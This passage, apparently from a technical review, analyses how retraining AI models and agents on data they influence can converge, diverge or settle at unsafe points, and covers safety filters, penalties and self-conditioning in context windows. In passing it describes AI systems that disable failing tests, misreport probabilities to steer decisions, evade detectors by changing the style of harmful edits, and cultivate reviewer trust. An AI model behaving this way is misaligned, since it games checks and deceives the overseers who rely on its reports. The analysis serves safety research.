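For the model and the world to settle together, Brown and colleagues require

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

Since ρ = εβ/γ, this condition is the same as ε + ρ < 1, whereas the basic theory needs only ρ < 1. Repeated risk minimization then converges to a stable pair, meaning a distribution the model leaves unchanged and a model that is best for that distribution.

Their example shows why the condition is stricter. The loss is squared error, so β/γ = 1, and the outcome follows the rule

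d(next) = 1 + εd + εθ.

Let ε = 0.6, so that d(next) = 1 + 0.6d + 0.6θ, where d is the latest outcome and θ is the model's prediction. Start with an outcome of 1. If the model always predicts 1, the outcomes are 2.2, 2.92, 3.35 and so on, approaching 4. They would also converge under any other fixed model. If developers instead retrain every round, the model predicts the latest outcome, so d(next) = 1 + 1.2d. The outcomes are then 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and so on, growing without limit. If the next outcome didn't depend on the latest one, the rule would be d = 1 + 0.6θ, and retraining would converge.

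Waiting for the world to settle before each retraining does not, in general, relax the condition. Brown and colleagues show that the long-run distributions of two models can differ by up to ε/(1 − ε) per unit of distance between the models. Multiplying this by β/γ gives the feedback strength of a loop in which the developer waits, and it is below 1 exactly when ε + ρ < 1.

Waiting can even do harm. Suppose that higher predictions gradually lower the outcome, according to

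d(next) = 10 + 0.9d − 0.9θ.

If developers retrain every round, θ equals the latest d, the last two terms cancel, and the outcome is 10 from then on. If they wait for the outcome to settle before retraining, a prediction of θ leads to a long-run outcome of 100 − 9θ. A prediction of 9 then leads to an outcome of 19, a prediction of 19 leads to −71, and the swings keep growing. Developers who leave an agent in service for months and then retrain it on the accumulated results are also waiting. The new version is trained on the environment's full response, which may be much larger than the initial response.

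*How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) gives a method for estimating a model's long-run effect on the state before the state settles. The loss just after a deployment differs from the long-run loss, so a short trial can lead to choosing the wrong model. The algorithm compares recent deployments to estimate how the next state depends on the model and the present state. In one dimension, suppose that raising θ by one unit moves the next state by s, and that a fraction m of any change in the state carries over to the following round. The long-run effect is then s/(1 − m). If m is 0.9, the long-run effect is ten times the initial one.

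In one simulation, the influence of an old state took 64 deployments to fade by 99%, but the algorithm still came close to the best long-run loss within 50. It relies on the influence of old states fading and on the data following a distribution of a known form. Even under these assumptions, the proof guarantees only that the algorithm gets close to a point where small changes to the model no longer reduce the long-run loss.

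These conditions are all hard to check in a real system. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. They recommend reading their guarantees as conditional, so that retraining is sensible if the world does not respond too strongly to its history or to the model.

### When one action decides the next choices

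A Markov decision process is the usual model for a sequence of decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution, transition probabilities P, and rewards r. P gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by δᵏ. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.99, the effective planning horizon is about 100 steps.

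In an ordinary Markov decision process, a policy affects which states occur but not the transition probabilities or rewards. If an agent deletes a file, for example, the environment only moves to another state. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) studies the case where the deployed policy can change the transition probabilities and rewards too. For instance, if reviewers come to trust an agent and read its edits less carefully, the transition probabilities change because the same faulty edit is now more likely to reach the released product.

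M(π) is the environment that results when developers deploy the policy π. As with models, π is stable if no other policy gets more reward in M(π), and optimal if no other policy π′ would get more reward in its own environment, M(π′). Mandal and colleagues show the difference with an example that has one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy chooses a with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b. The only stable policy is θ = 0, which gets a reward of ½ per step. A policy with θ = ¼ averages ½ + ε/8, because choosing a some of the time raises the reward for b.

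Their version of retraining finds the best policy for the current environment each time. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure v, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The total reward is the sum of these visits times the rewards, so it is linear in v. This is a problem for retraining because, as with the linear loss described earlier, a tiny change in the environment can switch the best choice from one extreme to another.

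Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, (λ/2)‖v‖², from the total reward. This step, called regularization, discourages the policy from concentrating its visits on a few states and actions. It also gives the objective the curvature that strong convexity supplied in the basic theory. Retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalized objective if

λ > 12 S^{3/2} (2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ)/(1 − δ)⁴,

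where S is the number of states, and εᵣ and εₚ limit how much the rewards and the transition probabilities change per unit change in v.

This condition is very demanding. With ten states, δ = 0.9 and both sensitivities equal to 0.001, λ would have to be about 200,000, although the total reward is at most 10, so the penalty would almost entirely determine the policy. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In simulations with δ = 0.9, one agent steered through a grid while others could override its moves. With λ = 1, retraining settled when the others adjusted smoothly to the agent's policy but did not settle when they adjusted abruptly. For a given response, retraining settled only when λ was large enough.

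The number of states is a further obstacle, because an agent's state could include every file on a computer. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, Mandal and Radanović (2024) prove convergence under conditions that depend on the number of features describing each state and action, rather than on the number of states. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features, and nobody has shown that a software project can be described by features that meet this assumption.

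Retraining of this kind aims for a stable policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first algorithm that reaches a performatively optimal policy in polynomial time. The algorithm shifts the policy slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, then measures how well each version performs in the environment that results from deploying it. It uses many such comparisons to decide how to update the policy. The number of measurements grows roughly as 1/τ⁴, where τ is the acceptable error, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many measurements.

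The algorithm assumes that the environment responds smoothly and that a bonus for random behaviour outweighs the environment's response. The resulting policy is optimal for the reward plus this bonus. Chen and Huang also assume that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency, which means no policy can avoid unsafe states. Developers could meet this assumption by starting some runs in every state, but starting a run with a wiped disk or a leaked password makes sense only in a simulation.

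### Local and global stability

In the basic theory, developers need no limit on sensitivity if they choose at random among several models. Farina and Perdomo extend that result to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that the result extends to policies only in a weaker sense.

Suppose that developers draw a policy from a mixture μ at the start of each run, and that the environment responds to the policy they drew. Write V(π′; M(π)) for the total reward that a rival policy π′ would earn in the environment that π brings about. The global gap of the mixture is

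max over π′ of [average over π from μ of V(π′; M(π))] − average over π from μ of V(π; M(π)).

A mixture is globally stable if this gap is zero. As before, the rival does not trigger a response of its own.

For each environment, the rival's advantage can also be written as a sum over states:

Σ visits(s) × gain(s).

The term gain(s) is the benefit of making the rival's choice once in state s and then returning to the deployed policy. The sum equals the rival's true advantage if visits(s) counts the rival's own visits. The local gap uses the deployed policy's visits instead. A mixture is locally stable if no rival has a positive average advantage when visits are counted this way.

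Mandal proves that developers can always make the local gap as small as they like, even if the environment responds abruptly. After each deployment, the algorithm raises the probability of actions that did well, with larger increases in states that the policy visits often. The local gap of an equal mixture of the deployed policies then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of deployments. To estimate the gains from each action, developers must return to the states that the policy visited and try every action there. They can do this in a resettable sandbox but not with a live bank account.

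The same method fails for the global gap because nobody observes which states the rival would have visited, and those states change if the transition probabilities change from one deployment to the next. Farina and Perdomo do not face this problem because they evaluate a rival model on the same data as the deployed one.

### The survival chain

Mandal uses an example called the survival chain, which Anthropic's Fable 5 model generated, to prove that the two kinds of stability differ. A policy has to survive H stages to win a prize, and a single failure ends the run. At each stage, the policy chooses action 1 or action 2. In world A, action 1 is always safe and action 2 fails with probability q. In world B, the roles are reversed. When developers deploy a policy, the environment becomes whichever world gives that policy the lower chance of survival.

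The proof compares any deployed policy with two rivals, one that always chooses action 1 and one that always chooses action 2.

1. A policy that chooses action 1 with probability y survives a stage with probability 1 − q(1 − y) in world A and 1 − qy in world B. The product of these two numbers is largest when y = ½, where it equals (1 − q/2)².
2. The environment always becomes the worse world for the policy, so its chance of surviving all H stages is at most (1 − q/2)ᴴ.
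3. In either world, one of the rivals survives for certain and the other survives with probability (1 − q)ᴴ. Their average is (1 + (1 − q)ᴴ)/2.
4. The rivals' average therefore beats every deployed policy by at least (1 + (1 − q)ᴴ)/2 − (1 − q/2)ᴴ, measured as a share of the prize. The same holds for every mixture of policies, and at least one of the rivals does as well as the average.

The table shows what happens when q = 0.2.

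| Stages | Average survival of the two rivals | Highest possible survival of a deployed policy | Minimum gap, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| 2 | 82% | 81% | 1% |
| 10 | 55% | 35% | 21% |
| 50 | 50% | 1% | 49% |

With a single stage, choosing at random is as good as committing to one action. Over many stages, a policy that keeps choosing at random will almost certainly make at least one wrong choice, and one wrong choice can be fatal. A policy that always takes the same action is either right at every stage or wrong at every stage, so it gets through all of them about half the time.

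Developers cannot get the same result by flipping a coin between the two committed policies, because the environment responds to the one they draw. Either policy ends up in the world where its action is risky, and with ten stages it survives only 11% of the time.

Developers do best by mixing two nearly even policies, one leaning slightly towards action 1 and the other slightly towards action 2. The two policies lead to opposite environments, so at any given stage each action is safe in half the runs, and changing the choice at a single stage gains almost nothing. The local gap approaches zero as the policies get closer to even, but with ten stages the global gap stays at about 21%.

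The environment in this example is unusually hostile because it always changes to the deployed policy's disadvantage and switches worlds abruptly. Most software does not behave like this, but an attacker who studies an agent's habits and plants traps where it tends to go might create similar conditions.

### How large the remaining gap is

Developers can limit the global gap if the deployed policy does not change the transition probabilities too much. Let ω be the range of the transition shift: for every state and action, and whatever the policy, the probabilities of the next states stay within a total difference of ω from some fixed reference. They may jump abruptly within that range, and the rewards may change in any way. Under this assumption, Mandal gives an algorithm whose global gap after T deployments is at most

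√(ln A/(2T))/(1 − δ)² + δω/(1 − δ)³,

where A is the number of actions. More deployments shrink the part that contains T, but the part that contains ω remains. If ω is zero, the remaining gap disappears. Sequences of decisions are therefore not enough to defeat randomization; the deployed policy also has to change where actions lead.

The remaining term grows quickly with the horizon. With ω = 0.001 and δ = 0.9, it is 9% of the largest possible total reward. With δ = 0.99, it is almost ten times the largest possible total reward, so the bound guarantees nothing.

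Mandal calls a remaining gap of order δω/(1 − δ) unavoidable, but proves this only for algorithms that observe at most K/(24ω²) runs, where K is the number of actions. With 20 actions and ω = 0.1, that is 83 runs. The proof uses an example with a single decision and one hidden action that is better only while the policy rarely uses it. With enough runs, an algorithm can close the gap in that example, because local and global stability coincide when there is only one decision.

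No amount of data closes the gap in the survival chain, where ω equals q. The size of the gap depends roughly on the product of the risk and the number of stages. A 20% risk over 10 stages and a 2% risk over 100 stages both leave a gap of about a fifth of the prize.

### Long tasks with irreversible steps

None of this work tested language-model agents, so its lessons for them are inference. Suppose, for example, that an agent moves a company's records to a new database without making a backup. A better plan would be to make a backup, check that it can be restored, and only then move the records. Making the backup gains nothing if the agent never uses it, so a review that changes one step at a time may find nothing to improve. Developers can't find the better plan from the agent's logs either, because no logged run includes a backup. They would have to try whole alternative plans, preferably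 in a copy of the system.

The survival chain also suggests why it helps to make failures reversible. In the chain with a 2% risk and 100 stages, suppose the agent can save its progress after every 10 stages. A failure then loses only the current block of 10, and each completed block earns a tenth of the prize. For the nearly even mixture, the global gap falls from 20% of the prize to about 0.4%. The agent makes just as many risky choices as before, but an early mistake no longer prevents it from earning the rewards of later blocks.

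## Why a stable loop is not the same as a safe one

A loop can settle at an unsafe value, or keep changing without ever reaching one. Suppose a coding agent disables a failing test in θ percent of its runs, and developers train each new version to imitate the previous version's runs that reviewers accepted. Review halves the rate, and training examples from elsewhere add one percentage point, so the next version's rate is 1 + 0.5θ. This is the earlier one-parameter loop with a = 1 and b = 0.5. The developers have decided in advance that any rate above 1.6% is unsafe.

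Starting from 0, the rates are 1%, 1.5% and 1.75%, so the agent enters the unsafe region in the third round of retraining and stays there as its rate approaches 2%. The feedback strength of 0.5 guarantees convergence, but every starting rate leads to this unsafe value. The changes between versions shrink (1, 0.5, 0.25), so developers who watched only those changes would see the loop settling as it became unsafe. Monitoring the loss would not reveal the problem either, because at 2% the agent imitates its training data perfectly and its loss is zero, which makes it performatively optimal as well as stable.

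With b = −1, θ alternates between 0 and 1 and never settles, but it stays safe because it never exceeds 1. With the same b, a loop that started at −1 would alternate between −1 and 2 and enter the unsafe region every other round.

Stability is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. If an agent's rate of unsafe actions has levelled off, developers still need to know how high it is.

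### When the optimum is worse

Developers who know how the world responds could skip retraining and look for the performatively optimal model, but this may be more dangerous. Let θ lie between 0 and 4, and let the data have mean 1 + 0.5θ and variance 5 − θ. Raising θ then raises the data and makes them less spread out. With half the squared error as the loss, the performative risk is

PR(θ) = ½[(5 − θ) + (1 − 0.5θ)²].

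The term 5 − θ is the spread that no prediction can remove, and the other term is the squared gap between θ and the mean.

| θ | Mean of the data | Variance | Squared gap | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 (stable) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.125 |
| 4 (optimal) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Retraining sets θ to the mean of the latest data, so it follows the same path as before and converges to 2. The optimal θ is 4, even though that is 1 above the mean of the data it produces. If the unsafe region begins at 3, retraining from 0 never enters it, but the optimal θ is inside it.

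Hardt and Mendler-Dünner express learning and steering as two parts of the risk of a new model θ, where φ is the model now in service:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first part measures learning, and the part in brackets measures steering. Replacing 2 with 4 raises the risk on the present data from 1.5 to 3.5. But it also changes the data by making the world more predictable, which lowers the risk from 3.5 to 1.

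*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example in which the performatively optimal prediction clearly harms patients. A hospital provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Retraining never settles, because a prediction of 90% triggers extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%. The next model therefore predicts 20%, the extra care stops, and the risk returns to 90%. The performatively optimal prediction is exactly 70%, the closest a prediction can get to 90% without triggering the care that would lower the risk. Under the optimal model, these patients never receive the extra care that the unstable loop would give them half of the time.

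### How far apart stable and optimal models can be

Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model lies within a certain distance of every optimal one:

‖θ(optimal) − θ(stable)‖ ≤ 2L_z ε/γ.

Here ε is the sensitivity, γ is the strong convexity of the loss, and L_z is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. All three must be finite, and γ must be above zero. The result holds even when the feedback strength is 1 or more, but it does not guarantee that a stable model exists.

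To prove the bound, let d be the distance between the stable model and the optimal one. On the data that the stable model brings about, the optimal model's loss is higher by at least (γ/2)d², because the loss is γ-strongly convex and the stable model minimizes it on that data. Switching to the optimal model's own data can lower its loss by at most L_z εd, because the data move by at most εd. With each model judged on its own data, the optimal model must do at least as well as the stable one, so (γ/2)d² ≤ L_z εd. Dividing by d and rearranging gives the bound.

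If a stable model is farther than this distance from every unsafe model, the optimal models are safe too. In practice, the bound may be too loose to show that they are safe. Suppose the data in the last example take two equally likely values, one standard deviation above the mean and one below. Then ε = 0.5, γ = 1 and L_z is about 5.2, so the bound is also about 5.2. No two permitted models are more than 4 apart, so the bound doesn't rule out any of them as optimal.

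Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, found that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model. In their example, the data point z always equals εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². The performative risk is then (γ/2 − εβ)θ². Take β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, and let θ lie between −10 and 10. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so a model that starts at 8 moves to 6, then 4.5, and on toward 0. Although each round improves the fit to the latest data, the performative risk rises from −16 to −9, then −5.1, and on toward 0, the highest value possible.

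In this example, retraining converges to the worst model when the feedback strength is between ½ and 1. Miller and colleagues also proved that below ½ the performative risk is bowl-shaped, provided the data produced by intermediate models meets an extra condition. Developers can then find the optimum with standard search methods, though that optimum may still be unsafe.

### The incentive to steer

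*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) calculates how optimal predictions change a yes-or-no outcome. If the probability of a yes is p, the expected squared error is the squared gap between the prediction and p, plus p(1 − p). The second term is largest when p is 50%, which is why the biased coin became easier to predict as it became more lopsided.

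Suppose that 70% of patients would recover on a drug, and that a placebo effect moves the recovery rate 30% of the way from there to the published prediction. A forecaster who ignores the effect predicts 70% and is right. The performatively optimal prediction is 85%, which raises the recovery rate to 74.5%. This prediction is 10.5 percentage points too high, but the expected squared error falls from 0.210 to 0.201. If the placebo effect moved the recovery rate at least half of the way to the prediction, the optimal prediction would be 100%.

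Negative feedback reverses the comparison. Suppose a road would be clear on 70% of days, but predictions of a clear road attract traffic with the same strength. A forecaster who ignores this effect predicts 70%, and the road is clear on only 58% of days. The optimal prediction is about 59%, and the road is then clear on about 61% of days. The optimal prediction is more accurate than the 70% prediction and changes the outcome less.

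Forecasters who replace their models before the world has reacted predict honestly if they care only about the current round. But Tsoy and colleagues showed that when forecasters care about two rounds, the optimal first prediction is biased, because the bias makes the second round easier to predict.

Ordinary training often doesn't directly reward a model for such influence, but Krueger and colleagues found that selecting the best-performing models can reward it. Hudson adds that a model might also search for the prediction with the highest expected score.

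Hudson's remedy concerns a decision maker who asks a predictor what would happen under each available action and then chooses one. Suppose that action A succeeds with probability 50% and action B with probability 25%. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it reports both probabilities accurately, the decision maker chooses A and the expected score is −0.69. If it falsely gives A only a 20% chance but reports B accurately, the decision maker chooses B, so the false prediction about A is never tested and the expected score rises to −0.56.

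Now suppose two predictors compete, and each receives its own score minus the other's. If both know the true probabilities and report them, each has an expected score of zero whichever action the decision maker takes, so neither gains from an action whose outcome is easier to predict. The decision maker also judges each action by the most favourable prediction about it. If one predictor understates A's chances and the other reports the true 50%, the decision maker still chooses A, and the first predictor's expected score is −0.22. Hudson proved that the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve that result.

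Hudson also trained small neural networks on a problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let them earn reward by influencing the decision. Without competition, the networks became better at predicting the outcome of the chosen action and worse at predicting the outcomes of the others, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy improved. Networks that had already learned to steer the decision also did so less under competition.

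The proofs assume that all predictors have the same information. If one has no information and always gives even odds, its score is the same whatever happens. Subtracting that constant score leaves the other predictor's incentives unchanged, so it can again gain from steering. The proofs also assume that predictors influence the world only through the decision maker. A tool-using agent could act on the world directly to make its own prediction come true and its rival's fail, and a zero-sum score would reward it for doing so.

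### Which starting points lead where

Retraining can lead to very different outcomes even without an incentive to steer. *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Dong, Zhang and Ratliff, 2023) studies loops with several possible outcomes. An outcome's region of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it.

In one of their examples, a model predicts the probability θ of an event, and the event's true probability is

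p(θ) = exp(1 − 1/(1 − (θ − 1)²))

for θ between 0 and 1. This curve starts at 0, rises slowly and then steeply, and flattens out at 1. Both 0 and 1 are stable. If θ starts at 0.20, retraining gives 0.17, 0.11, 0.02 and then practically 0. If θ starts at 0.25, it gives 0.28, 0.33, 0.45 and eventually 1. The boundary between the two regions is at about 0.23.

If the event is an agent skipping a required check, 0 is ideal and 1 is a disaster. Both have a loss of zero, so developers cannot tell from the loss which way the loop is heading. The boundary also depends on the training method. For gradient descent on the performative risk, it is about 0.40, so a starting point of 0.3 leads to 0, while retraining from the same point leads to 1. Optimizing the performative risk is therefore safer here, unlike in the example with changing variance.

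Dong and colleagues show how to find part of a region of attraction without following every path. Suppose that, within a distance r of an optimal model, the performative risk rises by between c₁ and c₂ times the squared distance from that model. If the data also respond weakly enough, a model that starts within √(c₁/c₂)·r of the optimal model and is retrained in small steps will move close to it and stay nearby. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 4, the model must start within r/2. The path never goes farther than r from the optimal model, so the whole path is safe if every model within that distance is safe. The theorem does not cover complete refitting in each round, which may take larger steps.

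To use this result, developers need to know how the performative risk curves around the optimal model and how strongly changes in the data affect it. Both depend on D(θ) for models that nobody has deployed. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may be difficult to check in practice.

### Constraints on the model and on the data

A more direct approach is to forbid unsafe models. *Zero-Regret Performative Prediction Under Inequality Constraints* (Yan and Cao, 2023) minimizes the performative risk subject to a constraint g(θ) ≤ 0. In one example, an investor's purchases affect the returns on the assets, and the constraints limit each asset's share of the portfolio and the portfolio's risk. The investor knows g in advance, and so can check whether a portfolio is allowed without knowing D.

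Finding the best allowed model requires knowing how the data shift when the model changes. Yan and Cao assume that this shift is proportional to the change in the model. They estimate the shift by deploying a slightly altered model alongside the main one in each round.

The algorithm keeps the total violation over T rounds to the order of √T, so the average violation per round approaches zero, but violations can still occur early on. The total also adds up positive and negative values of g, so a comfortable margin in one round can cancel a violation in another. That may suit a budget, but if an agent deletes a customer's only backup, behaving well in later rounds does not restore it.

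A constraint on θ also does not limit the data that θ produces. In the earlier example with two equally likely values, suppose any data point above 3.5 does harm. When θ = 1, the higher value is exactly 3.5, so the data are safe. Retraining on these data gives θ = 1.5, which raises the higher value to 3.62. At the stable model, θ = 2, half of the data points are at 3.73. Developers who check only the data from the last deployment will approve a model that causes harm as soon as they release it.

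*Projected Gradient Descent for Constrained Decision-Dependent Optimization* (2025) therefore lets the data in the constraints respond to the decision as well. In its example, a parking system's prices affect how long people park, which in turn determines whether the system meets its constraints. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) requires the outcome to be acceptable with at least a chosen probability under the distribution that the decision itself produces. This form of constraint can also serve as a guardrail for language models. To apply either kind of constraint before a release, developers have to predict the relevant part of D(θ) for the new model. In the two-value example, they need to know how the higher value moves but not the lower one.

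Developers may know only roughly how the data will change in response to a model. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, start from a reference distribution for each model, based on past data or expert judgement. They define an ambiguity set around it, containing every distribution they consider plausible, and look for the model with the lowest worst-case loss. Their version of retraining chooses each new model using the ambiguity set of the last deployed one. They prove that it converges to a model stable in this worst-case sense, under conditions similar to those for ordinary retraining. In their experiments with a classifier that people adapt to, it converged faster than ordinary retraining and performed better on new data.

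This approach protects against errors in the reference distribution only if the ambiguity set contains the true D(θ). It also limits the average loss rather than the frequency of unsafe events. Developers can limit that frequency by leaving a margin m between the reference data and the unsafe region. If the true distribution is within a Wasserstein-1 distance w of the reference, at most a share w/m of the data can cross that margin. For example, if w = 0.01, m = 0.5 and the reference distribution has no data above 3, at most 2% of the true data lie above 3.5.

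### Staying inside a safe set

Control engineers call a set forward-invariant if a system that starts inside it always stays inside. In the loop with b = −1, the interval from −0.6 to 1.6 is forward-invariant, because retraining maps each θ in it to 1 − θ, which is also in it. With b = 0.5, no part of the safe region is forward-invariant, because every path ends at 2, outside that region. Forward invariance is closer than stability to what people mean by safety, because it concerns the whole path and a set that people chose.

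When a set is not forward-invariant, a controller may be able to make it so. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) reviews how engineers do this with barrier functions. A barrier function h is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Every safe state must have an action that keeps h from falling faster than a set limit, which shrinks to zero at the edge. A safety filter checks each command and replaces any that would exceed the limit with the closest one that would not.

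For a loop that moves in rounds, a suitable condition is

h(next) ≥ (1 − κ)h(now),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. If h is not negative now, it cannot be negative in the next round. In the loop with b = 0.5, let h = 1.6 − θ and κ = 0.5, so that each round may use up at most half of the remaining margin.

| Round | Retraining proposes | Filter allows | Remaining margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 1.6 |
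| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The loop now approaches 1.6 without crossing it. This limit is not performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces would return 1.8. The filter has to correct the loop for as long as the loop runs, and if someone switches the filter off, θ rises to 2.

Developers can apply this filter without knowing D, because the unsafe region is a set of models and they choose the model. If the region is instead a set of outcomes, they need to know how outcomes respond to the model. Suppose the outcome is 1 + bθ and must not exceed 1.6. When b = 0.5, any θ up to 1.2 is safe. Developers who believe that b is 0.4 would allow θ to reach 1.5, and the outcome would be 1.75. If they know only that b is at most 0.6, they can limit θ to 1 to keep the outcome at or below 1.6. An upper limit on b is therefore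 enough, although a cautious limit rules out some safe models.

Du and Chan found that guarantees weaken the more directly a language model controls a system. They are strongest when the model writes a program offline and engineers verify it before use. They are weaker when the model adjusts the settings of a conventional controller, and weakest when it chooses the actions itself. One system in the last group turns users' safety rules into formal logic and vetoes any action that would break them.

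A coding agent chooses its own actions, so a filter for it would have to predict what each command will do. This is feasible for a command that deletes a named file, but hard for a script that the agent has just downloaded. The filter must also always have a safe action to fall back on. Stopping is often safe, but not if the agent has shut down a server and not yet restarted it. Rare errors also add up over a long run. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of leaving the safe set, the chance of leaving it at least once in 500 steps is about 39%.

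### Putting safety into the loss

Developers could instead add a penalty for unsafe results to the loss, so that a low loss would mean a safe model. This is simplest when the unsafe region is a set of models. In the loop with b = 0.5, suppose the penalty is c times the amount by which θ exceeds 1.6. When θ = 1.6, the outcome is 1.8, and a small increase in θ reduces the squared error at a rate of 0.4 per unit. If c is above 0.4, the increase adds more penalty than it removes in squared error, so retraining stops at 1.6.

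The required penalty depends on how the data respond. If b is really 0.8, c has to be at least 1.36. A penalty of 0.5, which was more than enough before, would let θ rise to 3.75. Developers who can forbid every θ above 1.6 don't have to guess the right penalty.

Penalizing harmful data can fail to change where retraining converges. Suppose that developers in the two-value example add 3 to the loss for every data point above 3.5. Retraining compares models on existing data, so the penalty is the same for every model and does not affect which one is chosen. Retraining still converges to θ = 2, where half of the data are harmful.

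The penalty does affect the performative optimum. At θ = 4, half of the data points incur it, so the risk rises from 1 to 2.5. At θ = 1, no data point exceeds 3.5, and the risk of 2.125 is now the lowest. With a penalty of 2 instead of 3, the risk at θ = 4 would be only 2, so the optimum would still be unsafe. A penalty on harmful data thus works only if it is large enough and the training method accounts for the model's influence on the data.

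Reinforcement learning accounts for some of this influence because it scores an agent on the states its actions lead to, so a penalty for deleting a backup can change the agent's behaviour. But standard retraining still treats the environment's response to the deployed policy as fixed. If reviewers become less careful as they trust the agent more, the penalty will not deter the agent from building that trust.

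This assumes that the penalty measures the harm itself. In most systems, it measures something easier to observe, such as complaints or detector alerts. Kehrenberg and colleagues connect performative prediction to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They add that the data can change even if nobody deliberately manipulates the measure, as with the jammed country road.

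Suppose an agent makes 100 harmful edits a month and a detector catches 90 of them. The number of alerts falls to 45 if the agent makes half as many harmful edits, but also if it makes just as many in a style that the detector catches half as often. The penalty is the same in both cases, so training favours whichever change raises the rest of the loss less. Developers can tell the two apart only with a measurement that the loss does not use, such as reading a random sample of edits by hand.

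## Feedback within a single run through the context window

An agent's weights stay fixed during a run, but the text it reads keeps growing, and the agent wrote much of the new text itself. A language model chooses each piece of text according to how likely it is to follow the text already in the context window. If that text contains several mistakes, another mistake may be a likely continuation, just as a page full of misspelled words usually continues with more of them.

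The earlier calculations for long runs gave every step the same independent chance of going wrong. Feedback through the context window breaks this assumption, because the first mistake can make a second more likely. Suppose that the probability of a wrong step is

a + bx,

where x is the share of earlier steps that went wrong. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.8, an agent with a clean history errs on 2% of steps, and an agent that has erred on half of its steps errs on 42%. As in the loop with one parameter, the stable value is a/(1 − b), here an error rate of 10%. In the terms of the stateful theory, the history is the state of a world that responds to a fixed model.

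### Mistakes in the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested for this feedback with a simple task. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first step right. Yet when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

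Models also tend to do worse as their context gets longer, whatever it contains. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

With an entirely correct history, very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, including for the very large models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Increasing model size reduced the loss of accuracy from long contexts but not the loss from the model's own earlier mistakes.

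Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on did not show the effect. Reinforcement learning had trained these models to write out their reasoning before each answer, and the software removed that reasoning from the history after each turn. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Either the training or the removal of old reasoning could explain this. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not prevent the effect.

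Gemma3-12B also stayed accurate for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and the shortest context windows worked best. This works for a running total because the model needs only the last total and the dictionary. A coding agent with such a short window might lose the user's instructions. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers had mixed results. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking and gained almost nothing.

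Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. These are judgements about runs that had already failed, and an agent that repeats a bad action may be copying its history or may not know what else to try.

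### Wrong drafts and self-refinement

A coding agent's history contains failed solutions to the problem it is working on, and these may influence it more than a list of wrong totals would. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 8 tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. They asked each model to solve a problem from scratch, and then with one or two failed attempts in its context. The prompt told the model to check each attempt before writing its own solution. The failed attempts typically reduced accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points.

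The table shows the results on 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each model answered every problem 16 times.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
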